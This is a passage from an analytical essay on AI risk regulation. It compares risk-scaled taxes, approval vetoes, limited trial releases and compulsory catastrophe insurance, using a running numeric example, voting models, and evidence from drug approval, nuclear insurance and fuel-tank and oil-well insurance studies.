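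A regulator can use an independent assessment together with the developer's estimate. If it knew that the developer underestimated risk fivefold, it could multiply each of the developer's figures by five, which in this example would produce the right level of care for every project. To learn the size of the bias, the regulator would need a record of the developer's advance forecasts, including those of ordinary incidents and near misses. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

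A developer that expected the regulator to multiply its forecasts would have a reason to report lower ones. The assessor would therefore have to compare the reported forecasts with the documents the company used to make its decisions. An embedded evaluator is much better able to do this than someone who reads only the published report.

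## What changes when a skeptical party must approve?

A tax or the threat of a lawsuit lets the developer decide whether to proceed, while a veto gives that decision to someone else. Suppose the developer in the running example needs permission for the project worth $20 billion that no precaution makes safer, and the approver estimates the risk at 5%. The approver refuses, whatever the developer believes. To get approval, the developer has to produce evidence that lowers the approver's estimate to 2%, where the expected harm equals the project's value.

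A veto can stop good projects as well as bad ones. How often it does so depends on how many people must agree and how skeptical they are.

### Five judges

Suppose five developers could each carry out a project whose true value to everyone is −1. None of them knows this, so each estimates the value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and favors the project if its estimate is above zero. Each developer has a 16% chance of favoring the project. The project has a 58% chance of happening if any one developer may act alone, but only a 3% chance if three of the five must agree.

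The table compares this project with a good one, worth +1.

| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five may act | 58% | Over 99% |
| One unbiased judge | 16% | 84% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |
| One skeptic who marks every estimate down by 1 | 2% | 50% |

Compared with an unbiased judge, the skeptic stops about 14 more of every 100 harmful projects but also blocks 34 more of every 100 good ones. This is worthwhile only if harmful projects are at least two and a half times as common as good ones. The skeptic does better than a majority vote of five only if harmful projects are about 57 times as common. This is because the majority combines five separate pieces of information, while the skeptic applies a higher bar to just one.

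The majority's advantage disappears if the judges all make the same mistake. AI developers probably make similar mistakes, since they read the same research and hire from one another. A skeptic's caution still helps when the others share an error.

### Evidence that persuades a skeptic

The skeptic may mark results down out of stubbornness or because of a reasonable starting belief. Suppose the skeptic expects projects of this kind to be worth −1, with a standard deviation of 1. After one test as accurate as the judges' estimates, it weights the result and its starting belief equally, so it approves only if the test puts the project's value above 1. This is the same as marking the result down by 1. After four independent tests, it approves if the average is above 0.25. The skeptic now approves the good project 93% of the time and the harmful one 0.6% of the time. A stubborn skeptic who still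 subtracted 1 from the average would reject the good project half the time.

A veto also makes the developer value tests more. In the trillion-dollar example, suppose the 5% risk means that one system in twenty is certain to cause the disaster and the rest are harmless. A test passes every harmless system and fails 61% of the dangerous ones, so a pass lowers the approver's estimate from 5% to 2%. With full liability but no veto, the optimistic developer would pay at most $6 billion for the test, because it would otherwise go ahead without one. If it needed a pass to get approval, it would pay up to $16 billion. Its optimism, which makes it careless under liability, now makes it more willing to pay for the test because it thinks it has a 99% chance of passing.

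*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies how approval rules affect the search for evidence. In their model, a company pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether its product is good or bad. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. If the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it does just enough research for the evaluator to prefer approval. If the evaluator can keep asking for more research, it requires stronger evidence because it doesn't pay for the research, and the company gives up sooner on unpromising products.

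The evaluator does better if it announces its approval standard in advance and sets it lower than it otherwise would. The company then keeps researching longer, and both sides gain. If research is free and delay does no harm, this arrangement produces no mistakes, while the single-request rule lets too many harmful products through. But when research is expensive or delay is harmful, society often does better under the single-request rule, because a demanding evaluator loses too many good products. In this model, the company and the evaluator start with the same beliefs, so the model covers a company biased by profit but not one that underestimates the risk.

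A veto can also distort the kind of care people take. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an overseer who can only veto a government agency's new rules and sees only part of the agency's work. The veto can improve the rules, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. An AI developer seeking approval would have a similar reason to favor documented tests over less visible precautions.

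### How strict should the approver be?

Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, assume that the company knows more about its product than the regulator and the regulator has the higher standard. The regulator can deter companies from submitting the worst products, but it can't screen out those just below its standard. Raising the standard reduces mistaken approvals but increases mistaken rejections.

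When companies apply after a short period of testing, mistaken approvals are more likely for those that can test cheaply, which tend to be the largest. After a long period of testing, mistaken approvals are more likely for smaller companies. Carpenter and Ting found support for this pattern in American drug approvals. If it holds for AI, an approver should be especially wary of a rich developer that applies after little testing.

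The right standard also depends on the applicant's bias. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) consider companies that don't bear the full harm of a bad product. If a good product does little for anyone except the company, the company pursues it too eagerly, and the regulator should discourage the company with a stricter standard or, better, with liability. If a good product brings large benefits to others, the company gives up too easily, and the regulator should be more lenient.

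A bias in the developer's beliefs needs a different correction. An approver that relies on the developer's risk estimate has to scale it up, as described in the previous section. An approver that relies on independent tests doesn't need to adjust the test results for the developer's optimism, but it should treat the developer's decision to apply as weaker evidence of safety.

Suppose good and harmful projects in the five-judge example are equally common. If an unbiased developer applies for approval, the project has an 84% chance of being good. If the developer adds 1 to every estimate, the chance falls to 66%. If the approver knows only that at least one of five unbiased developers wanted to go ahead, the chance is 63%, because of the winner's curse again. Approvers should therefore require more testing when applicants are optimistic or when many developers are considering the same project.

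### Limited release before full approval

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model developers who are more optimistic than society and whose beliefs the regulator can't observe. Here too, a tax on actual harm fails to restrain optimists. A tax on the regulator's own estimate of harm also fails if developers can try a system on a small group of users first. An optimist expects the trial to go well, so it overvalues the trial and exposes too many people to it. To set the right tax, the regulator would have to know how optimistic each developer was, but developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

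Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users in a trial, then either permit full release or order the system withdrawn. Neither decision requires the regulator to know what the developer believes, and the policy still works if the developer couldn't pay for the harm. When the expected harm is low enough, the regulator skips the trial. When a release is irreversible, the regulator simply compares the benefits with the expected harm. Anthropic tried a voluntary version in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model before wider release.

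The policy is optimal partly by assumption, because Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, and a real regulator could be wrong. They accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risk. They also show that a tax could replicate the policy by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from it, but such a tax would effectively be a veto.

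### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

In the early twentieth century, companies in the United States could essentially sell a new drug whenever they liked. After about 106 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring companies to submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, Congress gave the agency more control over testing. Henry and Ottaviani compare the modern FDA to an evaluator that announces its standard before research begins.

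The FDA has made both kinds of mistake. Carpenter and Ting cite a controversial memo by an FDA scientist, who estimated that the painkiller Vioxx caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. A critic estimated that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call that second estimate plausible, but say it lacks a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no study confirming or refuting it. Mistaken rejections are hard to count because nobody can observe what a drug would have done if doctors had been able to prescribe it.

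Approval times vary widely between industries. Henry and colleagues report that drugs take an average of 12 years from the start of preclinical testing to FDA approval, and medical devices take three to seven years. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests, under a system that leaves much of the certification work to the industry. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Henry and colleagues suggest that aviation relies less on strict approval because it relies more on the threat of liability.

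Nuclear licensing also shows that approval doesn't guarantee safety. The reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979 had a federal operating license. The harm from excessive caution is harder to measure, because we can't observe how much coal unbuilt reactors would have replaced, and high construction costs stopped many of them anyway.

Approval need not replace liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval doesn't protect a drug company from lawsuits under state law. A year earlier, however, it had largely protected the makers of approved medical devices from such lawsuits. Henry and colleagues find that protecting approved products from liability makes sense only if a good product brings large benefits to people other than its maker. For AI, keeping liability would also reward unseen care, as it does when combined with a tax.

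### Does approval suit AI?

The case for requiring approval is partly that companies have little fear of fines. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies treat fines as a budget item, whereas a drug company can't sell anything without approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that a company that plans to release more products wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will review them. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would have the same reason to cooperate.

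Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubted that the drug system would suit frontier AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, but other companies can modify an AI model after its release in ways that change its risk. Drug regulators usually know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate their frequency from trials. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and a model might behave well in tests and badly afterward. Developing a model in secret is also easier than building an unlicensed reactor, although the largest training runs need so much computing power that data center operators could detect them.

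Carpenter and Ezell did not consider these problems permanent. Regulators might learn to define and test models better, and an industry with only a few large developers would be easier to supervise. But follow-up is weak even with approved drugs. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

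### Proposals to block AI models

In a June 2026 essay accompanying Anthropic's legislative framework, Dario Amodei called for a system modeled on aviation regulation. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favoritism. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that proposal would have no power to block a release.

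Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the government took Anthropic's models off the market without any such system. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that competing models carried similar risks.

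Fable returned after several weeks with tighter safeguards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders didn't know what had made the model too dangerous or what had made it safe enough to return. Cato opposes an FDA for AI, but it considered this informal process worse in some ways than a formal one, which would at least require the government to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Without a known standard, a developer also can't tell what evidence would persuade the government, so the veto gives the developer less reason to look for evidence.

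Congress has considered several narrower powers. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A draft Senate bill would combine a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care, and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

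In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would let a judge in Washington halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics complain the bill would let technology companies dictate an acceptable number of casualties.

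The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. A $1 trillion harm is far above the draft's threshold, but the government might struggle to convince a judge that a 5% chance of it is an imminent threat. An approval system stops the project unless the developer proves its case. A power to block puts the burden of proof on the government instead, so when nobody can prove much either way, the decision stays with the optimistic developer.

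### Who could be the skeptic?

A regulator is the obvious choice of approver because it can demand data and doesn't profit from a release. But the public blames officials more readily for disasters they permitted than for good products they held back, so officials may be more cautious than the evidence justifies.

A safety board inside the company would see more and could act faster, but it might not survive a serious conflict with the company's leaders. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

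Rival companies understand the technology and would suffer if a competitor's accident turned the public against AI, but they also gain when a competitor is delayed. Just Security cites a report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the order against Anthropic's models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models, which shows how mixed a rival's motives can be. Rivals would probably be more useful for providing evidence than for voting on approval.

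The people exposed to the harm have the strongest reason to be careful. Early in the twentieth century, a council of the American Medical Association screened drugs partly on patients' behalf. It could refuse its endorsement but couldn't demand more research. Henry and Ottaviani find that when nobody can demand more research, leaving approval to the patients' side can be best for society if the drug's price isn't too high.

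Representatives who gained nothing from an AI project would refuse any risk unless the developer paid them to accept it. Leaving damages aside, if they saw a 5% chance of $1 trillion in harm, they would want at least $50 billion for their permission. A developer could afford that for a project worth $60 billion, but not for one worth $20 billion. The veto works like a price based on the risk as estimated by the people in danger. It would need a representative who could speak for all of them, since otherwise any one person could hold out for more money.

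### Capture, delay and risks during training

A veto does little good if the approver comes to share the industry's optimism or depends on its favor. Suppose developers capture two of the five judges, who then approve everything. Under majority rule, the harmful project needs only one of the other three votes, so its chance of approval rises from 3% to 40%. Requiring all five to agree protects against this capture by holding the chance to 0.4%, but the other three judges then also reject 40% of good projects.

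Delay matters a lot for a technology that changes every few months. Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and wants faster approval for medicines developed with AI. In the five-judge example, if good and harmful projects are equally common, majority approval is still better than letting any one developer act unless the delay destroys more than about half of a good project's value. Requiring a single skeptic's approval becomes worse than letting any one developer act after a loss of just 11%, so a very skeptical approver has to decide quickly to be better than no approver.

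A regulator can approve a release sooner if it can reverse the release later, which it cannot do once a company publishes a model for download. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) shows that even when reversal is possible, a regulator should sometimes commit not to reconsider, because undoing an activity is costly.

A veto over releases also comes too late for dangers that arise during training or internal testing. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug can sit safely on a shelf, but thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still in testing at OpenAI.

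Suppose that $20 billion of the $50 billion expected harm in the running example comes from training and $30 billion from release. The developer, confident of approval, trains a system worth $20 billion, but the approver refuses to let it release the system. This prevents the $30 billion of expected harm from release, but society has already borne the $20 billion from training and gets no benefit. The expected net loss therefore falls only from $30 billion to $20 billion. If the developer had needed permission to train, the loss would have been zero.

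*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a schematic for approval regulation of frontier AI and notes that such schemes can cover development as well as sale. But before training begins there is no model to test, so the approver has to rely on smaller models, the developer's plans and forecasts of the new system's capabilities. An earlier veto can prevent more harm, but the approver has less evidence on which to base it. One compromise is to require permission at several points during training, so that each decision can draw on tests of the model so far.

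## How does compulsory insurance bring in an outsider's estimate?

Compulsory insurance can stop a developer until someone else is satisfied, as an approval system does, and charge it based on someone else's estimate of the risk, as a tax can. If a developer can't legally train or release a system without insurance, it needs an underwriter, the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk and at what price. The underwriter bases the premium on its own estimate of the risk, and the developer must pay that premium now, whether or not harm occurs later. The underwriter can also demand safeguards or refuse to insure the system. Unlike a regulator, an insurer loses its own money if its estimate is too low.

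Suppose the developer in the running example must carry insurance for 50, with amounts in billions of dollars. If the disaster happens, the insurer pays the first 50 of the 1,000 in damages and the developer pays the rest. An underwriter with the reference estimate charges a premium of 50 times the probability of disaster, which is 2.50 if the developer takes no care and 0.25 if it spends 2.30 on safety. The developer thinks both premiums are five times too high, but it has to pay, and it can lower the premium by spending more on safety.

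Insurance makes the developer less careful if the premium is flat, meaning it doesn't fall as care rises. The developer then considers only the 950 it would still owe, so it spends 2.25 on care, slightly less than the 2.30 it would spend uninsured. If a flat-premium policy covered the whole 1,000, the developer would spend nothing on care. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main reason to doubt that insurance can make anyone safer.

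According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies whose premiums don't account for it. A company with such a policy has passed part of its AI risk to an insurer without anyone estimating that risk.

### Why the law has to require it

If insurance were optional, the optimistic developer would not buy it. It expects a total cost of 3.30 if it is uninsured and 3.48 if it buys the coverage of 50, because it would pay 0.21 for protection it thinks is worth 0.04. The developers that most need an outside estimate are therefore the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily. Trout cites work by Jennifer Coats and Vickie Bajtelsmit (2021) as evidence that overconfident and optimistic people tend to buy too little insurance. People are especially likely to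 underinsure against rare, very large losses, in part because they round tiny probabilities down to zero.

Other research on overconfidence weakens the usual case for compulsory insurance. That case rests on adverse selection, in which people who know they are risky buy the most insurance, raising the price and driving safer customers away. Trout cites Alvaro Sandroni and Francesco Squintani (2007), among others, on markets where overconfident people go uninsured while anxious people buy insurance. The insured may then be safer than average, and a mandate may simply make cautious people pay for overconfident ones.

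This objection has less force for AI catastrophes. It concerns fairness among buyers, but the mandate would mainly protect outsiders. Cautious developers also wouldn't subsidize the others if each developer paid a premium that reflected its own risk. Trout adds that it is unclear whether companies sort themselves this way.

### How much does a limited policy correct?

With coverage of 50, the developer in the running example minimizes

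*x + 2.5e⁻ˣ + 9.5e⁻ˣ*

The second term is the premium, based on the underwriter's 5% risk estimate. The third term is the developer's own estimate of what it might still owe, which is 1% of 950 before any care. With insurance, the developer spends 2.48 on safety, up from 2.30, and the total cost falls from 7.30 to 6.65. This removes only about 27% of the excess over the lowest possible cost, 4.91. The remaining gap falls from 4.00 to 3.17.

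The correction is small because the underwriter's estimate applies to only a twentieth of the harm. The table shows how the correction grows with coverage. The last column is for the project that no precaution makes safer, which should go ahead only if it is worth more than 50.

| Coverage | Safety spending | Total cost | Share of excess cost removed | The project that no precaution makes safer goes ahead if worth more than |
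|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 7.30 | 0% | 10 |
| 20 | 2.38 | 7.01 | 12% | 10.8 |
| 50 | 2.48 | 6.65 | 27% | 12 |
| 250 | 3.00 | 5.50 | 76% | 20 |
| 500 | 3.40 | 5.07 | 93% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3.91 | 4.91 | 100% | 50 |

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which is the amount in the second row. The project worth 20 still goes ahead unless coverage exceeds 250.

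A higher price can't make up for low coverage. To bring safety spending up to 3.91 with coverage of 50, the underwriter would have to charge as if the starting risk were 81%, and any competitor could offer a better deal.

An insurer's conditions can achieve more than its prices. If no underwriter will insure the developer until it spends 3.91, it has to spend that much, however small the policy. But an insurer with only 50 at stake has little reason to insist on precautions that mostly prevent losses it wouldn't pay for. If it did insist, another insurer could win the business by requiring less care and charging a slightly higher premium. Conditions are therefore likely to achieve much more than prices only if the developer can't shop around or the law specifies what insurers must demand.

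Insurance could do harm if lawmakers limited a developer's liability to the amount of its coverage. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that American law caps nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, and that the cap does not limit the actual risk. With liability capped at 50 in the running example, the developer would consider only the premium and spend 0.92 on safety. The total cost would be 20.92, almost three times the cost under full liability with no insurance. Trout has argued elsewhere that liability for a narrow set of AI catastrophes should be strict, fall only on the developer, and be limited. Making liability strict and exclusive to the developer helps insurance work better, but a low limit could easily do more harm than the insurance prevents.

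### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout's framework starts with how far uninsured firms' care falls short of the ideal. Coverage lowers their care further through moral hazard, while insurers' loss prevention raises it, so insurance reduces harm only if the second effect is larger. If firms were already taking the right amount of care, insurers would have nothing to improve. The case for a mandate therefore depends on what is distorting firms' decisions.

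Earlier work, including Trout's own, treated firms' inability to pay as the main distortion in AI. Trout now thinks that competition, neglected safety research, the industry's shared reputation and overconfident founders matter at least as much. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only a guess, but it fits the running example, where the optimist takes too little care despite being able to pay the full trillion dollars.

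A fair premium corrects a company's low estimate of risk but doesn't reduce the pressure to race its rivals. A company that knows the risk and can pay for it already expects to pay as much in damages as the premium would cost. Insurance replaces that uncertain cost with an equal certain one, so the company races as fast as before. To influence such a company, insurers would need other tools, such as inspections, private safety codes and joint research. Trout expects these to raise the minimum standard of care, but not to the ideal level.

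Trout gives several reasons to trust insurers' estimates of rare disasters more than developers'. Pricing risk is insurers' main business, and they are used to doing it slowly and statistically. Those that have survived seem to have learned to charge more when a risk is very uncertain, which protects them against the winner's curse. Regulators also test whether insurers could survive bad years. European rules require enough capital to cover a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, so an insurer should fail only about once in 200 years. In the running example, the disaster would be near the edge of that test even by the reference estimate, under which a 0.5% risk remains after the developer's precautions.

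Still, an insurer won't necessarily be more skeptical than its customers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys may cover different companies, but the contrast gives little reason to assume underwriters already see dangers their customers miss.

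How hard insurers work to prevent losses depends on what they insure. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A large corporate customer may get detailed safety audits and ongoing technical advice, while small customers get a standard policy. An insurer can learn about a new kind of minor accident by selling a little coverage and studying the claims, but it can't learn about catastrophes that way without risking ruin. Trout finds this pattern in studies of pollution insurance, where coverage for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced accidents. Coverage for small, frequent pollution did little good and sometimes made firms less careful.

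### The mandate Trout proposes

Trout derives from this framework a mandate that is "narrow, deep and restrictive." It would require a lot of coverage for catastrophes but none for routine accidents. It would also encourage a specialized insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) and bar pure captives (insurers owned by the one firm they insure). Each feature affects how well an outside estimate of the risk can replace the developer's.

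The mandate covers only catastrophes because developers are slowest to correct a low estimate of catastrophic risk. A developer whose chatbot regularly invents company policies soon hears about it from customers and has a commercial reason to fix it. It gets no such feedback about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Existing insurance also tends to cover small accidents and exclude the largest ones, such as failures of critical infrastructure, so a mandate would make the most difference for catastrophes.

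The coverage has to be large because, as the table showed, the developer still relies on its own estimate for losses above the limit. Requirements can easily be too low, as oil and gas regulation shows. States require drillers to post bonds, money the state can use if a driller abandons a well. Ho finds in *Managing Environmental Liability* that in 11 of 13 states these bonds wouldn't cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well.

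A specialized insurer is more likely to form its own view of the risk. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on an engineering rating. An insurer without such staff might have to rely on the developer's account of its own safety.

Trout would ideally have a single insurer cover all the major developers, partly because that insurer would keep more of the benefit of its safety research. Having one insurer would also stop developers from shopping for the most optimistic underwriter, as they could with competing verifiers. But a sole insurer could overcharge or refuse good projects, and developers couldn't turn to another. Lawmakers would need to give developers some way to appeal a refusal. Otherwise, the insurer would become an approval agency without the usual safeguards.

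When a developer insures through a captive, its spending on safety can again depend on its own estimate of the risk. If the developer in the running example buys the required coverage of 50 from its captive, and the captive uses its parent's 1% estimate, the developer spends 2.30, the same as it would without insurance. Requiring the captive to charge the reference price doesn't change this, because the developer expects most of the premium to come back as the captive's profit. It therefore still thinks the coverage costs 50 times its own estimate of the risk. The premium influences the developer only if someone else keeps the money when no disaster happens.

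### Evidence from fuel tanks

The best evidence that outside pricing changes behavior comes from gas stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they had at least $1 million of coverage per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds, financed mainly by gasoline taxes, to provide this coverage. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's condition.

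By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

Private premiums depended heavily on risk. One large insurer's basic annual price ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. For a three-tank system from 1975 without corrosion protection, two insurers quoted $3,800 and $5,610 a year, and a third declined to insure it. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more than a basic single-walled one but would save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value, so even an owner who was sure the tank would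 never leak had a reason to buy the better one.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because of new federal standards for tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's initial rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

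Private insurance seems to have affected both how careful owners were and whether they operated at all. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout, where owners removed more of their old tanks. The rest came from sites that eventually closed. The sites that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak, though the share that closed was no larger than in Illinois.

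Owners had comparable coverage under both systems, so an improved ability to pay can't explain the difference, which makes the study unusually good evidence on outside pricing. But it compares premiums that vary with risk to a flat fee, and doesn't show how either compares with liability alone. In the running example, the equivalent change is a rise in safety spending from 2.25 to 2.48, not from 2.30 to 2.48. The study also follows only one policy change, and Michigan had more room to improve because it began with older tanks and more leaks. Yin and colleagues call for similar studies of the nine states that later closed their own funds.

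AI risk would be harder to price than the risk of a tank leaking, because an insurer can check a tank's age, material and leak history and compare it with many thousands of others.

### Evidence from oil and gas wells

Insurance also makes firms able to pay for damage, and a 2001 Texas law provides evidence on this effect. The law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage they couldn't cover themselves. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often afterward, while large drillers' compliance didn't change meaningfully. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market.

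That account comes from *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), which attributes the change to the law's effect on bankruptcy. Before the law, small firms could cause damage and then avoid paying for it by going bankrupt. Afterwards, most of their production moved to larger firms with better records, and some high-cost drilling that may not have been worth its social cost stopped. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) similarly argue that insurance for fuel tanks can work where fines fail, because small firms escape fines through bankruptcy.

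The Texas result is weaker evidence about underestimated risk. Insurers based premiums on each driller's safety record as well as its finances, so their pricing may explain some of the improvement among small firms. The lack of change among large drillers doesn't show that their estimates were already right, because the law required less new insurance from firms that could pay for their own damage.

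The running example can separate the two effects. Suppose the optimistic developer has assets of only 500. Without insurance, it spends 1.61 on safety and the total cost is 11.61. If it must buy coverage of 50, it can pay victims more. When the premium is based on the developer's own estimate, the total cost falls to 10.80, entirely because of this greater ability to pay. When the premium is based on the reference estimate, the total cost falls further, to 8.68, so for this developer the outsider's pricing matters more than the extra money.

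Oil companies have also found ways to escape their liabilities. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little revenue often pass to smaller firms, which are less likely to plug them. An AI developer might likewise move its riskiest project into a subsidiary or a startup that the insurance mandate didn't cover. The mandate would therefore have to apply to the dangerous activity, whatever the size of the company carrying it out.

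### The critics and cyber insurance

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out the general case against relying on insurers in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout's summary of the critics, insurers often fail to control moral hazard, fail to coordinate with one another, and charge too little in order to win customers. Insurers may also encourage customers to tick boxes or hide information, which reduces the customers' liability without reducing harm.

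Hiding information is a particular problem when the aim is to correct a low estimate of risk. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025), writing on cyber insurance and its lessons for AI, found that after a security breach, insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging findings. This helps the company in court but makes it harder to learn what went wrong. Another study that Trout cites found that cyber insurers' growing use of data and technology had changed their behavior very little.

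In the running example, the developer would have to spend another 0.69 to halve the expected claims by making the system safer. If lawyers could halve them for 0.20 by making it harder for victims to prove their case, the insurer and the developer would both prefer to hire the lawyers, which would lower the premium without reducing the risk.

Trout accepts that this is the worst way for insurance to fail, but replies that clear, strict liability would leave lawyers less to do. A developer gains little by hiding its carelessness if it owes damages regardless of how careful it was. This answers only part of the objection, because victims must still prove that the developer's system caused the harm, and strict liability can give a company more reason to hide the cause, as Ramakrishnan warned. A mandate would work better alongside a duty to report incidents to someone other than the insurer.

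A second reply is that cyber insurance differs from the proposed mandate. Most cyber policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes, and cyber insurers deal with criminals who keep changing their methods. The AI mandate would involve a few large customers and very large policies, and insurers have done better elsewhere under those conditions. According to Trout, even Abraham and Schwarcz agree that niche insurers can reduce losses effectively. But AI developers also face criminals who misuse their models, and the technology changes faster than most software. The cyber market may therefore be a better guide to AI than fuel tank insurance is, and its record is less encouraging.

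### Would a mutual share its members' optimism?

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, Lawfare, September 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies insure one another. It argues that existing liability law won't be enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements instead of expert investigations. The mutual insurer would put the companies' own money at stake, enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research.

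Like Trout, the other two authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems. All three also helped write *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which lists a dedicated mutual for frontier developers as one possible way to cover extreme risks, alongside government support and bonds whose investors lose money in a catastrophe. Its other authors include employees of insurers and brokers and people from Anthropic and OpenAI, although according to the report, not every author endorses every claim.

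The main precedent is nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners realized that one company's accident could ruin them all. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on their safety, and a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Owners must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspections now influence premiums. The institute mostly relies on peer pressure, but it once helped force out a plant owner's senior executives by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the system an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though one that depends on the regulator's power to revoke licenses.

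The timing of these reforms is less encouraging for AI. Since 1975, federal law had required each reactor owner to help pay for a major accident at any other owner's plant. But the payments were due only after an accident, and Trout notes that owners set up no effective body to police one another until Three Mile Island. Sharing losses gave them a reason to watch one another only to the extent that they expected losses. An AI mutual founded before any disaster would depend on members who haven't learned from one.

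Joint ownership is a much smaller problem than sole ownership. Suppose five similar developers own a mutual equally, and the mutual charges the reference price for coverage of 50. The optimist thinks the premium is far too high, but expects to get back only a fifth of the resulting profit. It spends 2.45 on safety, compared with 2.48 if outsiders owned the insurer and 2.30 with a captive that it owns alone.

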